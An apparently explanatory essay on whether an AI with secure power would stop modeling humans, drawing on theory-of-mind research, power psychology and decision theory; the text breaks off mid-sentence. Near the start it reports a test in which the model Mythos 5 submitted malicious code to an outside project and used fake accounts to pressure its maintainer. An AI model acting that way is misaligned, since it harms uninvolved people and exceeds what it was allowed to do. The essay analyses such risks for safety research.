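# Would a powerful AI stop modeling humans once it no longer needed them?

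## What is the argument, and what would it mean for the modeling to degrade?

A human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want, feel and do. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on designing advanced AI safely, used the term for models that a system learns from what people say, do and approve of, and for models that imitate other parts of human thinking. An AI that works among people needs them to approve its budget, answer its emails and leave it switched on, so it will do better if it can predict how they will respond. An agent's instrumental dependence is the degree to which its success at its own goals depends on what people do. The question is what would happen to an AI's human model if the AI acquired secure power, meaning a position in which no human action could seriously set back its goals.

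The answer matters because some kinds of restraint depend on noticing potential harm. A driver who would never knowingly hit a pedestrian still has to see the pedestrian. Similarly, an AI that avoids an act because it foresees that someone would be hurt would lose that restraint if it stopped foreseeing such harm, even if its values didn't change.

Current AI systems already sometimes fail to act on what they know about a harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by people outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, according to AISI (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently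 attacked even where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. It is hard to tell whether the model failed to consult this knowledge or consulted it and gave it no weight, because in its reasoning it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

### Where a language model's human model comes from

Language models learn to model humans from text. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, which amounts to estimating the probability p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). People wrote most of the text, and they wrote it for reasons, so a network that can guess at the writer will predict the writing better, even though the training objective doesn't refer to people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formalizes this idea by describing a writer with beliefs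 B and desires D who forms an intention I, which produces an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances, but inferring something like B, D and I from the opening of a document helps the network predict the rest.

Andreas tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia. One type of author believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, whom the text didn't identify. After training a small network on 10,000 of these articles, Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an unseen article with 98% accuracy. Setting that internal state to the average for A-type articles made the network write A-type propositions 89% of the time, so its representation of the author affected what it wrote. Real writers are much more complicated,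 and Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a much larger network, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The network completed a short story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David has been seeking the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that sensibly, the network has to keep what Linda doesn't know separate from what David wants.

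Next, in post-training, developers adapt the pretrained network into an assistant, reasoner or agent, for example by adjusting its parameters to make the replies they prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues favor the view that this stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the network can already simulate.

### The argument in steps

The argument has no standard statement. Reconstructed, it runs:

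1. Modeling people costs something, in computation, attention and fresh information.
2. The return on that cost comes mainly from instrumental dependence. An agent predicts people because its success turns on what they do.
3. Secure power ends the dependence.
4. So an AI with secure power stops modeling people, or does much less of it.
5. Restraint toward people needs the modeling. An AI holds back from a harmful act because it notices the harm.
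6. So the restraint lapses too.

Premise (1) has some experimental support. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a text game in which objects move between containers while characters walk in and out of the room. The player can tell another character something, ask for information, or pass. Telling or asking loses the player half a point, so doing well requires keeping track of who knows what. Among the 28 language models tested, the most recent matched human players at tracking other characters' knowledge, even when they had to answer at once with no written reasoning. When Ackerman lengthened the stories, adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had small, inconsistent effects on these immediate answers, but adding some kinds of change in what a character knew or believed made them less accurate. Letting models reason in writing before they acted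 raised accuracy, even for older models. Keeping track of minds does seem to use something that a network has in limited supply, but for a system with enormous resources, the amount used could be too small to be worth saving.

Premise (2) relies on a general point from Zhu (2026), *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, that a model captures selected properties relevant to its purpose and need not reproduce every detail of reality. If people stop being relevant to the purpose, the model can leave them out, and a branch of reinforcement-learning theory makes that precise. But a language model acquired its human model because the training text was full of people and modeling them improved its predictions during pretraining, not because it depended on anyone. Dependence might therefore explain why an agent goes on using the model afterwards, but not why it has the model in the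 first place.

The usual analogies for the step from (2) to (3) are experiments on people who gain power and the conduct of states. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said, and AI that can do the producing and the fighting would end that need. His argument resembles the one above, but only the argument about modeling depends on (4). A state that no longer needed its citizens could neglect them while still understanding them perfectly.

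Premise (5) applies only to restraint that depends on the AI understanding people. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists several safety methods that do not rely on the AI modeling people, including designs that let operators interrupt a system safely, penalties for side effects on the world, and containment. If any of these worked on a very powerful AI, it would work whether or not the AI understood the people being protected. The essay adds that penalties for side effects make most sense for agents acting directly in the real world, which probably need human models anyway.

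### Four things "degrade" could mean

Step (4) doesn't specify what stops. It could be modeling effort, the computation and attention that an agent spends on predicting people in a given decision. In that case, the AI could work out how its choice affects someone but doesn't. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a small-scale example. On a set of short social scenarios, the open model Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so this was worse than chance, and the errors must have been systematic. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2%, closing about half of the gap. The failure had nothing to do with power, and Saxena and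 colleagues leave open whether the remaining errors reflect a missing ability. But on a good share of the questions, the model had what it needed to predict the character's behavior and didn't apply it.

Upkeep, which is separate from ability and effort, means gathering new information so that a human model stays accurate as people change. Suppose an AI runs a region's water supply and consults its human model carefully before every decision, but last learned anything about the residents thirty years ago. Since then they have moved, grown old and taken up new kinds of work. The AI is as able as ever and is making the effort, but its predictions are wrong because its information is out of date.

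The modeling capability itself could also degrade. This is the AI's learned ability to predict people, whether or not it is using that ability. Training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If someone retrained an assistant for years on nothing but readings from industrial sensors, until it lost the ability to predict people, telling it to think harder about the people its work affects would not help. Marks and colleagues mention sensor data as one kind of training that might make future assistants less like the human characters they started from, though they don't predict forgetting.

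Finally, an AI could keep its own model of humans intact but build successors that never had one. Capable systems without human models already exist in narrow domains. Marks and colleagues cite the game-playing networks of 2017, which started from random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without human demonstrations. *Thoughts on Human Models* proposes building similar systems deliberately, as a safety measure, and suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. It also warns that fully separating an AI from information about humans is hard, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

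Premises (1) to (3) apply more strongly to some of these cases than to others. Effort and upkeep use resources continuously, so an agent that gets nothing in return has a reason to cut them. A capability already stored in a network's weights takes almost no resources to keep, so the argument gives no reason to delete it. It would have to be lost by accident, as a side effect of training for something else. Training a successor on human text, however, takes resources that the builder could use elsewhere, though copying the old weights might take fewer. The cases also differ in how easily anyone could reverse them. A reminder may be enough to restore effort, if something prompts it. A successor that never learned about people would have to learn about them from scratch.

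None of the four is a loss of concern for people. Being concerned for people means giving their interests weight for their own sake when choosing what to do. An AI could predict people very well without caring about them, and it could also care about them but be badly informed.

### Two replies

One objection to (4) is that an AI that has learned to predict people will keep that ability. There is decent evidence that language models keep it at least through post-training. Marks and colleagues report that tools for breaking a network's activity into interpretable features, when fitted to a pretrained model, typically still work on the post-trained version. They also describe a direction in several networks' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. They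 compare this to how evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses instead of growing new limbs from nothing. If that is right, the same machinery predicts people and produces the assistant's own conduct, and it is hard to see how an AI could lose the ability to predict people without also losing that conduct.

Marks and colleagues give some cautions. Reused features may be easier to interpret than others, which would partly explain why researchers find reuse. Small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appear to have learned new abilities from scratch, and much more post-training could make assistants less like the networks they came from. Even if all the evidence holds up, the reply only concerns capability. An AI could retain everything it learned about people and still make no effort to apply it, let its information become outdated, or build successors without that knowledge.

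The other reply is an objection to (5). Noticing a harm restrains an agent only if it minds causing that harm, so an AI's model of humans protects nobody unless the AI also cares about them. Exposure to people may not make it care. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, rejects the hope that human preferences will rub off on an AI through its training data and its dealings with people. It predicts that an AI's preferences will be related to human ones, but in a strange and complicated way.

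To an AI with no concern for people, a model of them is only a tool. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that modeling people is very close to manipulating them, because a good psychological model shows what mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Ackerman's game has a mild version of this. AI models that could reason before acting were better at deciding when to keep quiet, and also much better at lying to opponents. They were more likely to give up the half point to mislead an opponent who believed the truth, and to keep it when the opponent was already wrong. The rules rewarded this, so it isn't evidence of malice, but it does show that the models could use the same knowledge of other minds to help a teammate in one round and deceive an opponent in another.

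If this second reply is right, the lapse in modeling matters less than the argument supposes. An indifferent AI that stops predicting people loses no restraint, because its model of humans never supplied any, and it may even become worse at manipulating them. People would still be at risk, because the AI's need for them was what had kept it in check. Secure power removes that need directly, by Duvenaud's shorter route, however well the AI still understands people. The argument about modeling applies most strongly to a different kind of AI, one that has some concern for people but acts on it only when it happens to notice them.

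## Do people pay less attention to others when they gain power?

Social psychologists have studied a version of premise (2) in people. In 1993 Susan Fiske argued that people pay attention to whoever controls their outcomes. An employee whose pay and hours depend on a manager has good reason to learn what annoys the manager, and ends up with a detailed picture of the manager as an individual. The manager depends much less on any one employee, so has less reason to study the employee and can rely on a stereotype.

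Fiske offered three explanations for the manager's inattention. Powerful people may not need to attend to subordinates to get what they want. They may be unable to, because a manager has many subordinates and limited attention. Or they may not want to, if they enjoy dominating others. The first explanation resembles premise (2) and would apply to any agent that chooses where to direct its attention. The second might not apply to an AI with enormous computing resources, though it is a common explanation of the human case. KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013), a radio report on the research, starts from the idea that powerful people are too busy.

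Some evidence suggests that people watch those above them. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr et al., 2016) cites experiments in which people followed the gaze of high-status individuals more closely and tended to remember high-status faces better. But this doesn't show that people who gain power stop watching those below them. To test that, researchers have to compare people who have power, or feel that they do, with people who don't.

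Ten years after Fiske, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a broader account, the approach-inhibition theory of power. They defined power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They distinguished it from status, the respect that others grant, according to Psych Safety's summary of the theory, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. They argued that power makes people notice rewards, feel good, think quickly and act on impulse, while people without power notice threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. They also proposed that power makes people more inclined to see others as means to their own ends. That is a different failing from inattention, because using people requires some understanding of them.

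Power in this sense is control over others, whereas secure power is freedom from what others can do. People who have one usually have the other, but not always. A hermit who grows all his own food doesn't depend on anyone, but he has no control over others. Fiske's explanation, that powerful people pay less attention to others because they don't need them, concerns secure power, while most of the experiments concern control over others.

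### The letter E and the sarcastic email

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) ran four experiments and a correlational study on whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's position. In the experiments, some participants wrote about a time when they had power over another person. Psychologists call this kind of exercise a prime because it is supposed to put people in a certain frame of mind for what they do next.

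In Experiment 1, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which makes it look backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to the other person. Participants with the high-power prime were more likely to draw it from their own point of view than those with a low-power prime, who had written about someone having power over them. Nobody had asked them to consider how the letter would look to others, so the task measures whether people adopt another perspective without prompting.

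In the story used in Experiment 2a, the participant and a colleague have a bad meal at an expensive restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The colleague then emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The participant knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way to tell. Participants rated how sincere the friend would find the message. The average rating was 3.74 in the high-power group and 4.84 in the low-power group, so the high-power group was worse at setting aside what only they and the colleague knew. The difference is 0.77 in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread among individuals. That is a big effect for social psychology, but it came from 42 students, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 (almost no effect) to 1.41 (a very large one). Experiment 2b also tested whether people allow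 for what others don't know, with the same result.

In Experiment 3, participants identified emotions in other people's expressions. Those primed with high power made more mistakes than a control group that received no power prime. The correlational study, which used no prime, found that people who scored higher on measures of power as a personal characteristic scored lower on perspective-taking. This correlation does not show whether either causes the other.

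### Motor resonance

Some evidence also comes from the brain. When someone watches another person act, some of the brain networks they would use to perform the action themselves become more active, which neuroscientists call motor resonance. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), tested whether feeling powerful reduces it. They randomly assigned participants to write about having power over someone, about someone having power over them, or about what they did the day before. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand. Each pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and the twitch is bigger when that part of the brain is more excitable.

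The twitches were smaller in the high-power group than in the low-power group. Sukhvinder Obhi later told interviewer Howard Kaplan that the powerful participants "weren't really mirroring." The sample was small. *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014), an article in the University of Toronto student newspaper The Varsity, reported a recommendation to repeat the experiment with more people.

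A later study from Obhi's laboratory, also small, found a similar pattern with a different kind of rank. *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019) compared "leaders", who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed, with "followers", who had fewer. After exclusions, 27 of the 38 volunteers remained. On average, watching the ball-squeezing video increased the twitches by 14% among followers and reduced them by 26% among leaders. The researchers didn't assign follower counts, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

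It is also unclear how much motor resonance has to do with understanding people. Farwaha and Obhi acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for some of its proposed links to empathy and to inferring mental states. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* reports an experiment with 35 people in which stronger resonance was associated with higher emotional empathy scores. However, resonance appeared only when participants watched a hand grasp another person, not when it grasped an object. This suggests that a video of someone squeezing a ball is poorly suited to detecting resonance.

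Farmer and colleagues looked for an effect on behavior instead. People lift or lower a finger slightly faster when they see someone else make the same movement, and the size of this difference measures how much they automatically imitate. Across five experiments, the researchers varied the status of the person on the screen, gave participants power over that person in a card game, or used the writing exercise. None of these changed how much people imitated, and the data favored no effect in all five experiments. The finger movements had no goal, unlike squeezing a ball, so this doesn't directly contradict Hogeveen and colleagues. But if power generally made people less responsive to what others do, these experiments should probably have shown some sign of it.

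### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The sarcastic email experiment (Experiment 2a) has had the most thorough retest. In Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychological experiments at about twenty sites, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) ran it with 2,969 people, most of them students, after asking the original researchers for advice on the procedure. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group averaged 3.80. Cohen's d was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so even the largest effect compatible with these data is about an eighth of the original estimate.

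The high-power group's average hardly changed between the two studies, while the low-power group's fell from 4.84 to 3.80. So in the original study, the participants thinking about their own powerlessness stood out by making more allowance for what the friend didn't know, and that extra allowance disappeared in the much larger sample.

Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues proposed a reason why such exercises might sometimes fail. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), they argued that the effect of recalling an experience of power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Ebersole and colleagues had found that the length of what people wrote made no difference, but length is a poor measure of ease, so this doesn't rule out the explanation. Still, an effect that depends on how easily people remember an experience is a weaker basis for an analogy with AI than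 the original paper seemed to provide.

Many Labs 3 didn't repeat the forehead task, but Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) did in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, with one sample in person and others online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The odds ratio compares the odds of a given response in the two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. Overall it was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. This is less damaging than the result for the email, because the interval is compatible with no effect and with moderate effects in either direction.

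The writing exercise has also produced weak results for an unrelated claim, that feeling powerful makes people better at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested the effect of power on motor skill in 603 people and found a d of 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Perhaps remembering an episode of power has little effect on people.

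*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that used the same kind of prime and the same test of facial expressions as Experiment 3 but got the opposite result, with power improving accuracy at recognizing emotions. Schmid Mast also ran that experiment, so she and her colleagues were not neutral observers. But they list all the experimental results they knew of on power and the accuracy of reading people, 16 in total. Power reduced accuracy or perspective-taking in six, improved accuracy in five and made no significant difference in five. Three of the six negative results come from Galinsky and colleagues' paper, and three of the five positive ones come from Schmid Mast's.

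Bombari and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues, then under review, pooled the results of many studies and found that powerful people read others slightly more accurately. The average correlation between power and accuracy was 0.07, so power would account for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy between people. The results varied so much that the average describes few of the studies well. People whom experimenters put in higher positions were better at recalling what others had said. In live interactions such people were worse at interpreting others' cues, but Hall and colleagues doubt this finding because of problems with the methods. Dominant people who were responsible and empathic read others better, while aggressively dominant people read them worse.

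In live interactions, it is hard to infer how much attention people pay to others from how accurately they read them. In one experiment that Bombari and colleagues list, powerful participants had trouble reading their subordinates because the subordinates' signals were ambiguous. A boss may watch an employee closely and still misjudge them because the employee is careful to reveal nothing.

### The largest meta-analysis

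The largest synthesis of research on power, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), is much more favorable to the theory. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants in total, and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, more positive feeling and less inhibited behavior. It was also associated, more weakly, with less attention to threats, less deliberate thinking, less negative feeling and less caution.

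That list doesn't include perspective-taking or accuracy in reading people. Attention to rewards and threats might include attention to people, since a boss can be a source of both, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the boss. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't support the findings from the forehead task or the sarcastic email, and its results from 269,534 participants aren't evidence that power makes people stop understanding others.

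Sabey and colleagues found that power influences behavior through attention, thought and feeling, but mostly through feeling. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account from Sabey's university, contrasts this with psychologists' long-standing assumption that power works by changing how people think. Wei and Jiao's *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (2025), a separate Chinese-language meta-analysis of 245 samples, found that people's sense of their own power explained their behavior better than their objective power did. Objective power made people less inhibited when it made them feel powerful, but its direct effect was to make them more inhibited.

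Testing the effect of feeling powerful is therefore different from testing the effect of being independent. A student who spends a few minutes remembering a summer as head lifeguard may feel powerful, but still depends on the same people as before. Fiske's explanation was about who actually controls whose outcomes. So when the writing exercise doesn't change how people read an email, that is evidence against the idea that feeling powerful reduces perspective-taking, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people pay close attention to those they depend on.

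Experiments that assign people to high- and low-power roles come closer to testing dependence. Eleven of the 16 results that Bombari and colleagues collected are from such experiments. Power improved accuracy in reading others in three, reduced it in three and made no significant difference in five. The roles lasted only for the experiment, and accuracy is not the same as attention. Still, these results don't suggest that people reliably read others worse when they have power over them.

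### Lost ability or lower inclination?

Even if power does sometimes reduce perspective-taking, the experiments are poor evidence that it destroys the ability. A person who could work out what a friend knows before a short writing exercise can surely still do so afterwards. The forehead task measures what people do spontaneously, and Galinsky and colleagues describe its result as people being less inclined to adopt another person's perspective.

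Their test of emotional expressions looks more like a test of ability, because it has right answers and participants know to look for them. But scores can also depend on effort, and Bombari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that powerful people are less motivated to be accurate. An experiment that paid for correct answers could help to separate ability from motivation. If powerful participants then scored as well as the others, that would suggest they had been able to read the faces without payment but hadn't tried as hard.

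Obhi and his co-author Michael Inzlicht have explained their motor resonance result in different ways. In KMUW's report, Obhi says that power fundamentally changes how the brain operates, which could suggest a loss of ability. Inzlicht told The Varsity that everyone has the mental apparatus for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. By 2019 Obhi was telling Kaplan that these are "default effects," which people can avoid once they know about them. He pointed out that a middle manager can be the least powerful person in one meeting and the most powerful in the next. If power damaged the ability to understand people, the manager would have to lose and regain that ability from one meeting to the next.

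In the terms used for AI, any loss of attention to others that power causes in people would be a drop in modeling effort, similar to Llama-3.1-8B's failure to apply what it knew about a character's mind. These experiments don't test the other kinds of degradation, because they don't follow anyone through decades in power to see whether an unused skill fades or a ruler's picture of the public becomes outdated.

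### Language models in high- and low-status roles

Language models learned from text by and about people, so they might reproduce human habits around power even where the reasons for those habits are missing. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play people of different rank in conversation. The 14 pairs of roles included principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, and head chef and sous chef. Human judges agreed that 96.5% of the pairs of characters differed in status.

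The measure closest to attention was language coordination, the tendency to adapt one's style to the other speaker's. People do this more when they are the lower-ranking speaker, as we would expect if they were paying closer attention. Vijjini and colleagues measured it with eight kinds of common word, such as articles, prepositions and personal pronouns. They first had the models play conversations between two principals and between two teachers, to find out how often each role normally uses each kind of word. When a principal then talked to a teacher, the principal scored a point for each kind of word they used at a rate closer to the teachers' norm than to the principals' own, giving a score from 0 to 8.

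Vijjini and colleagues also tested persuasion and unsafe requests. One character tried to change the other's mind or asked for something a model should refuse, and another model judged whether the attempt worked. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the low-status character. For persuasion and unsafe requests, it covers the attempts that character made.

| Model | Language coordination (0–8) | Successful persuasion (%) | Compliance with unsafe requests (%) |
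|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 6.7 | 20.5 / 26.6 | 7.0 / 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 / 7.0 | 25.0 / 30.9 | 8.1 / 11.5 |
| Phi | 6.6 / 6.0 | 18.3 / 24.7 | 6.4 / 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 / 6.4 | 16.9 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 / 3.9 | 19.5 / 23.2 | 6.1 / 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 15.7 / 18.2 | 5.2 / 7.4 |

Low-status characters coordinated slightly more in every model, but the differences were not statistically significant. The two GPT models scored about 4 out of 8 in either role, roughly what a coin toss for each kind of word would produce. So the models showed little of the human pattern in which the subordinate adapts more.

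Status did have other effects. High-status characters were more persuasive in all six models, and their unsafe requests succeeded more often. In four models, including both GPT models, high-status characters said "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders do. Words like "I" and "my" made up 2.3% of GPT-4.1's words when it played the subordinate and 1.7% when it played the superior. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effects to GPT-5 and told it not to show them, its rate of compliance with unsafe requests fell below 0.5% for both ranks.

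The models were only playing a principal and a teacher, so the principal had no real control over the teacher's salary. Neither model had anything to gain from studying the other, so on Fiske's account there was no reason for their attention to differ. The small difference in coordination is consistent with that account, but also with several others, and word frequencies are a crude measure of attention. A better test would make one model's success actually depend on the other and vary the degree of dependence.

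The experiment suggests another way human habits of power could reach an AI. If an assistant is a character drawn from human text, as Marks and colleagues propose, an AI in charge of something might behave like the people in charge in that text, including by ignoring its subordinates. The results on pronouns and persuasion show that models pick up some habits that go with rank. But the evidence is weak on the measure closest to ignoring someone, and these six models are no longer the most capable.

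### What carries over to an AI

Fiske's point about need is the part of the human theory that applies best to AI. Any agent that has to ration its attention has a reason to direct it toward whatever most affects its success. This reasoning doesn't depend on assumptions about human nature, and decision theory has a formal version of it. Experiments on people have neither established nor refuted Fiske's point, because most of them changed participants' sense of power without changing how much they depended on others.

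Much of the rest is about human bodies and moods. Sabey and colleagues found that power changes behavior largely through feeling, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI to become cheerful and impulsive when it gains power. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) reviews research that connects power with testosterone, cortisol and dopamine, and animal studies in which dominant individuals have more of certain dopamine receptors than their subordinates. Some of this research is shaky. For example, Tobore repeats the claim that standing in an expansive posture raises testosterone, which a larger study failed to confirm. But even the solid findings concern animals that evolved in ranked groups, where rank affected who got food and mates. An AI has no such history, except secondhand through what people have written.

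Powerful people are also never as secure or independent as the AI in this argument, which would no longer need humans. Managers can lose their jobs and presidents can lose elections, and both need other people to grow their food and treat their illnesses. The students in Many Labs 3 spent about half an hour in the experiment and then went back to depending on professors, landlords and friends. Psychologists who study power compare people who differ somewhat in how much they depend on others, and have never observed anyone who could do without other people altogether.

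## When does it pay an agent to model people?

Decision theorists have a way to calculate how much an agent would gain by predicting others, however little it needs them. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. If x is the unknown fact, a is the agent's choice and U(a, x) is the payoff, then:

value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, x)]

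E means the average over the possible values of x. The first term is the average payoff if the agent learns x and then makes the best choice. The second is the best average payoff it can get without learning x. Learning x is worthwhile only if the resources it takes are worth less than the difference between the two terms.

### A port with a crew that might strike

Suppose an AI runs a port whose crew will either work tomorrow (probability 0.8) or strike (probability 0.2). The AI can rely on the crew or hedge by using slower machines that don't need a crew. The table shows what the port produces in each case.

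| The AI's choice | Crew works (0.8) | Crew strikes (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the crew | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Hedge | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Predict, then choose | 100 | 70 | 94 |

Without a prediction, the AI does best by relying on the crew, for an average payoff of 84. With a correct prediction, it relies on the crew when they will work and hedges when they will strike, which raises the average to 94. Predicting the crew therefore adds 10, and if the computation and attention required reduce the payoff by 3, the AI should still do it.

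Now suppose the AI automates the port until the crew's effect is a hundredth as large. The machines produce almost everything, and for the small part that still depends on the crew, every number in the table shrinks to a hundredth. Predicting the crew is now worth 0.1. If it still costs 3, the AI should stop; it should continue only if the cost has also fallen below 0.1. An AI that stops is no longer putting effort into modeling the crew, but it is still as able to predict a strike as before, and a strike is just as likely.

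The AI would stop modeling the crew well before it had secure power. Predicting the crew was worth 10 units of output at the start and uses up 3, so it stops being worthwhile once the crew's effect falls below 30% of its original size. At that point, a strike could still reduce the AI's output by 24 units if it was relying on the crew. So the argument from lost dependence to lost modeling only requires dependence to fall until predicting the crew is worth less than the output it uses up.

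The resources that prediction takes matter as much as the stakes. If better hardware cut them from 3 to 0.003, the AI should go on predicting the crew even in the automated port. Keeping its model of the crew up to date could still take more resources than running it, because learning what the crew currently wants takes sensors, conversations or some of the crew's time.

An AI could also stop predicting people it badly needs, if they rarely surprise it. In the original port, if strikes are rare enough that the AI would do better to rely on the crew when it has no prediction, predicting strikes is worth 50 times the probability of a strike. For a crew that strikes one day in a hundred, that is 0.5 units, less than the 3 units the AI would save by not predicting, so it would simply rely on the crew every day. If the crew later grew angry, the AI might not find out until they walked off.

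Neglected upkeep weakens the case for effort too. Suppose the AI's forecasts are right 90% of the time, whether the crew is going to work or strike. Predicting is then worth 6.6 instead of 10. At 80% accuracy it is worth 3.2, barely more than its cost, and at about 71% it is worth nothing, because the AI does just as well by ignoring the forecast. An AI with an outdated picture of its crew would have less reason to consult it, although it might also have a good reason to bring it up to date. (All these sums count only the port's output, so they would change for an AI that also valued the crew's welfare.)

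### Do people weigh the cost of understanding others?

People seem to make a similar calculation, at least in a game. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, had participants search a small grid for treasure. A barrier might block the way to a chest, and to pass it the participant needed an amulet that only one of several wizards held. The participant didn't know which wizard had it, but computer-controlled expert characters did. On each turn, the participant could take a step or stay still and watch another character take one. An expert's path might reveal the right wizard, but only if the participant worked out which chest the expert was after.

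Ying and colleagues compared participants' choices with a model that watches another character only when watching is cheaper than acting at once. It calculates the expected cost of watching as:

Q = Σᵢ pᵢ [c·Tᵢ + Cᵢ]

Each i is a guess about what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is the probability that the guess is right. If it is right, learning what there is to learn would take Tᵢ turns of watching, each at a cost of c, and the search that remained would cost Cᵢ.

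Across four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch the expert had a concordance of 0.89 with how long they did, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ying and colleagues also tested a version that reasoned about the expert's mind but ignored the effort of doing so, and it watched for too long. The difference was clearest in three maps where the participant started close to the wizards. Searching alone took little effort there, and people hardly watched the expert.

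This study is better evidence for premise (2) than most of the experiments on power because it varied what participants could gain from understanding someone else. It also shows that the premise should be read broadly. The other characters couldn't help or hinder the participants, but participants still watched them for the information their movements revealed. An AI that no longer needed anyone's labor or permission could still find people useful as a source of information, and perhaps in other ways.

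Whether modeling people helps an agent also depends on the setting. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) asks when an AI should reason about other minds, and describes ASIST, a US defense research program that built AI coaches for search and rescue teams. The coaches had some ability to infer what team members were thinking, but this was largely redundant because the teams could do well without much social interaction. Gurney also cites simulated negotiations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped agents in unpredictable settings and hurt them in simple ones.

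In Gurney's own model, which nobody has yet tested, reasoning about minds is useful only when the parties know different things. An AI that could listen in on the crew's strike vote wouldn't have to infer how they felt about striking. Its upkeep would be thorough, yet it might put almost no effort into working out what the crew thinks. Power that came with enough surveillance could therefore reduce perspective-taking even while the AI depended completely on people.

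### Models that leave people out

In the port example, the agent already has a model of humans and may or may not consult it. Reinforcement-learning theorists have asked what an agent needs to put in its model in the first place. In their usual setup, the agent takes an action a when the environment is in state s. The agent then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A model m is a pair (r, p), the agent's version of the rewards and probabilities. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions.

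To plan, an agent scores states by looking ahead. Given some estimate v of how good each state is, it can score a state under policy π as the expected immediate reward plus the estimated worth of wherever it lands next:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

A is the action that π chooses, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. T_π is the Bellman operator, and an agent that keeps applying it arrives at the true value of following π.

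Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when one model can stand in for another. Let Π be the set of policies the agent will consider and V the set of estimates it will use. Models m and m̃ are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if and only if:

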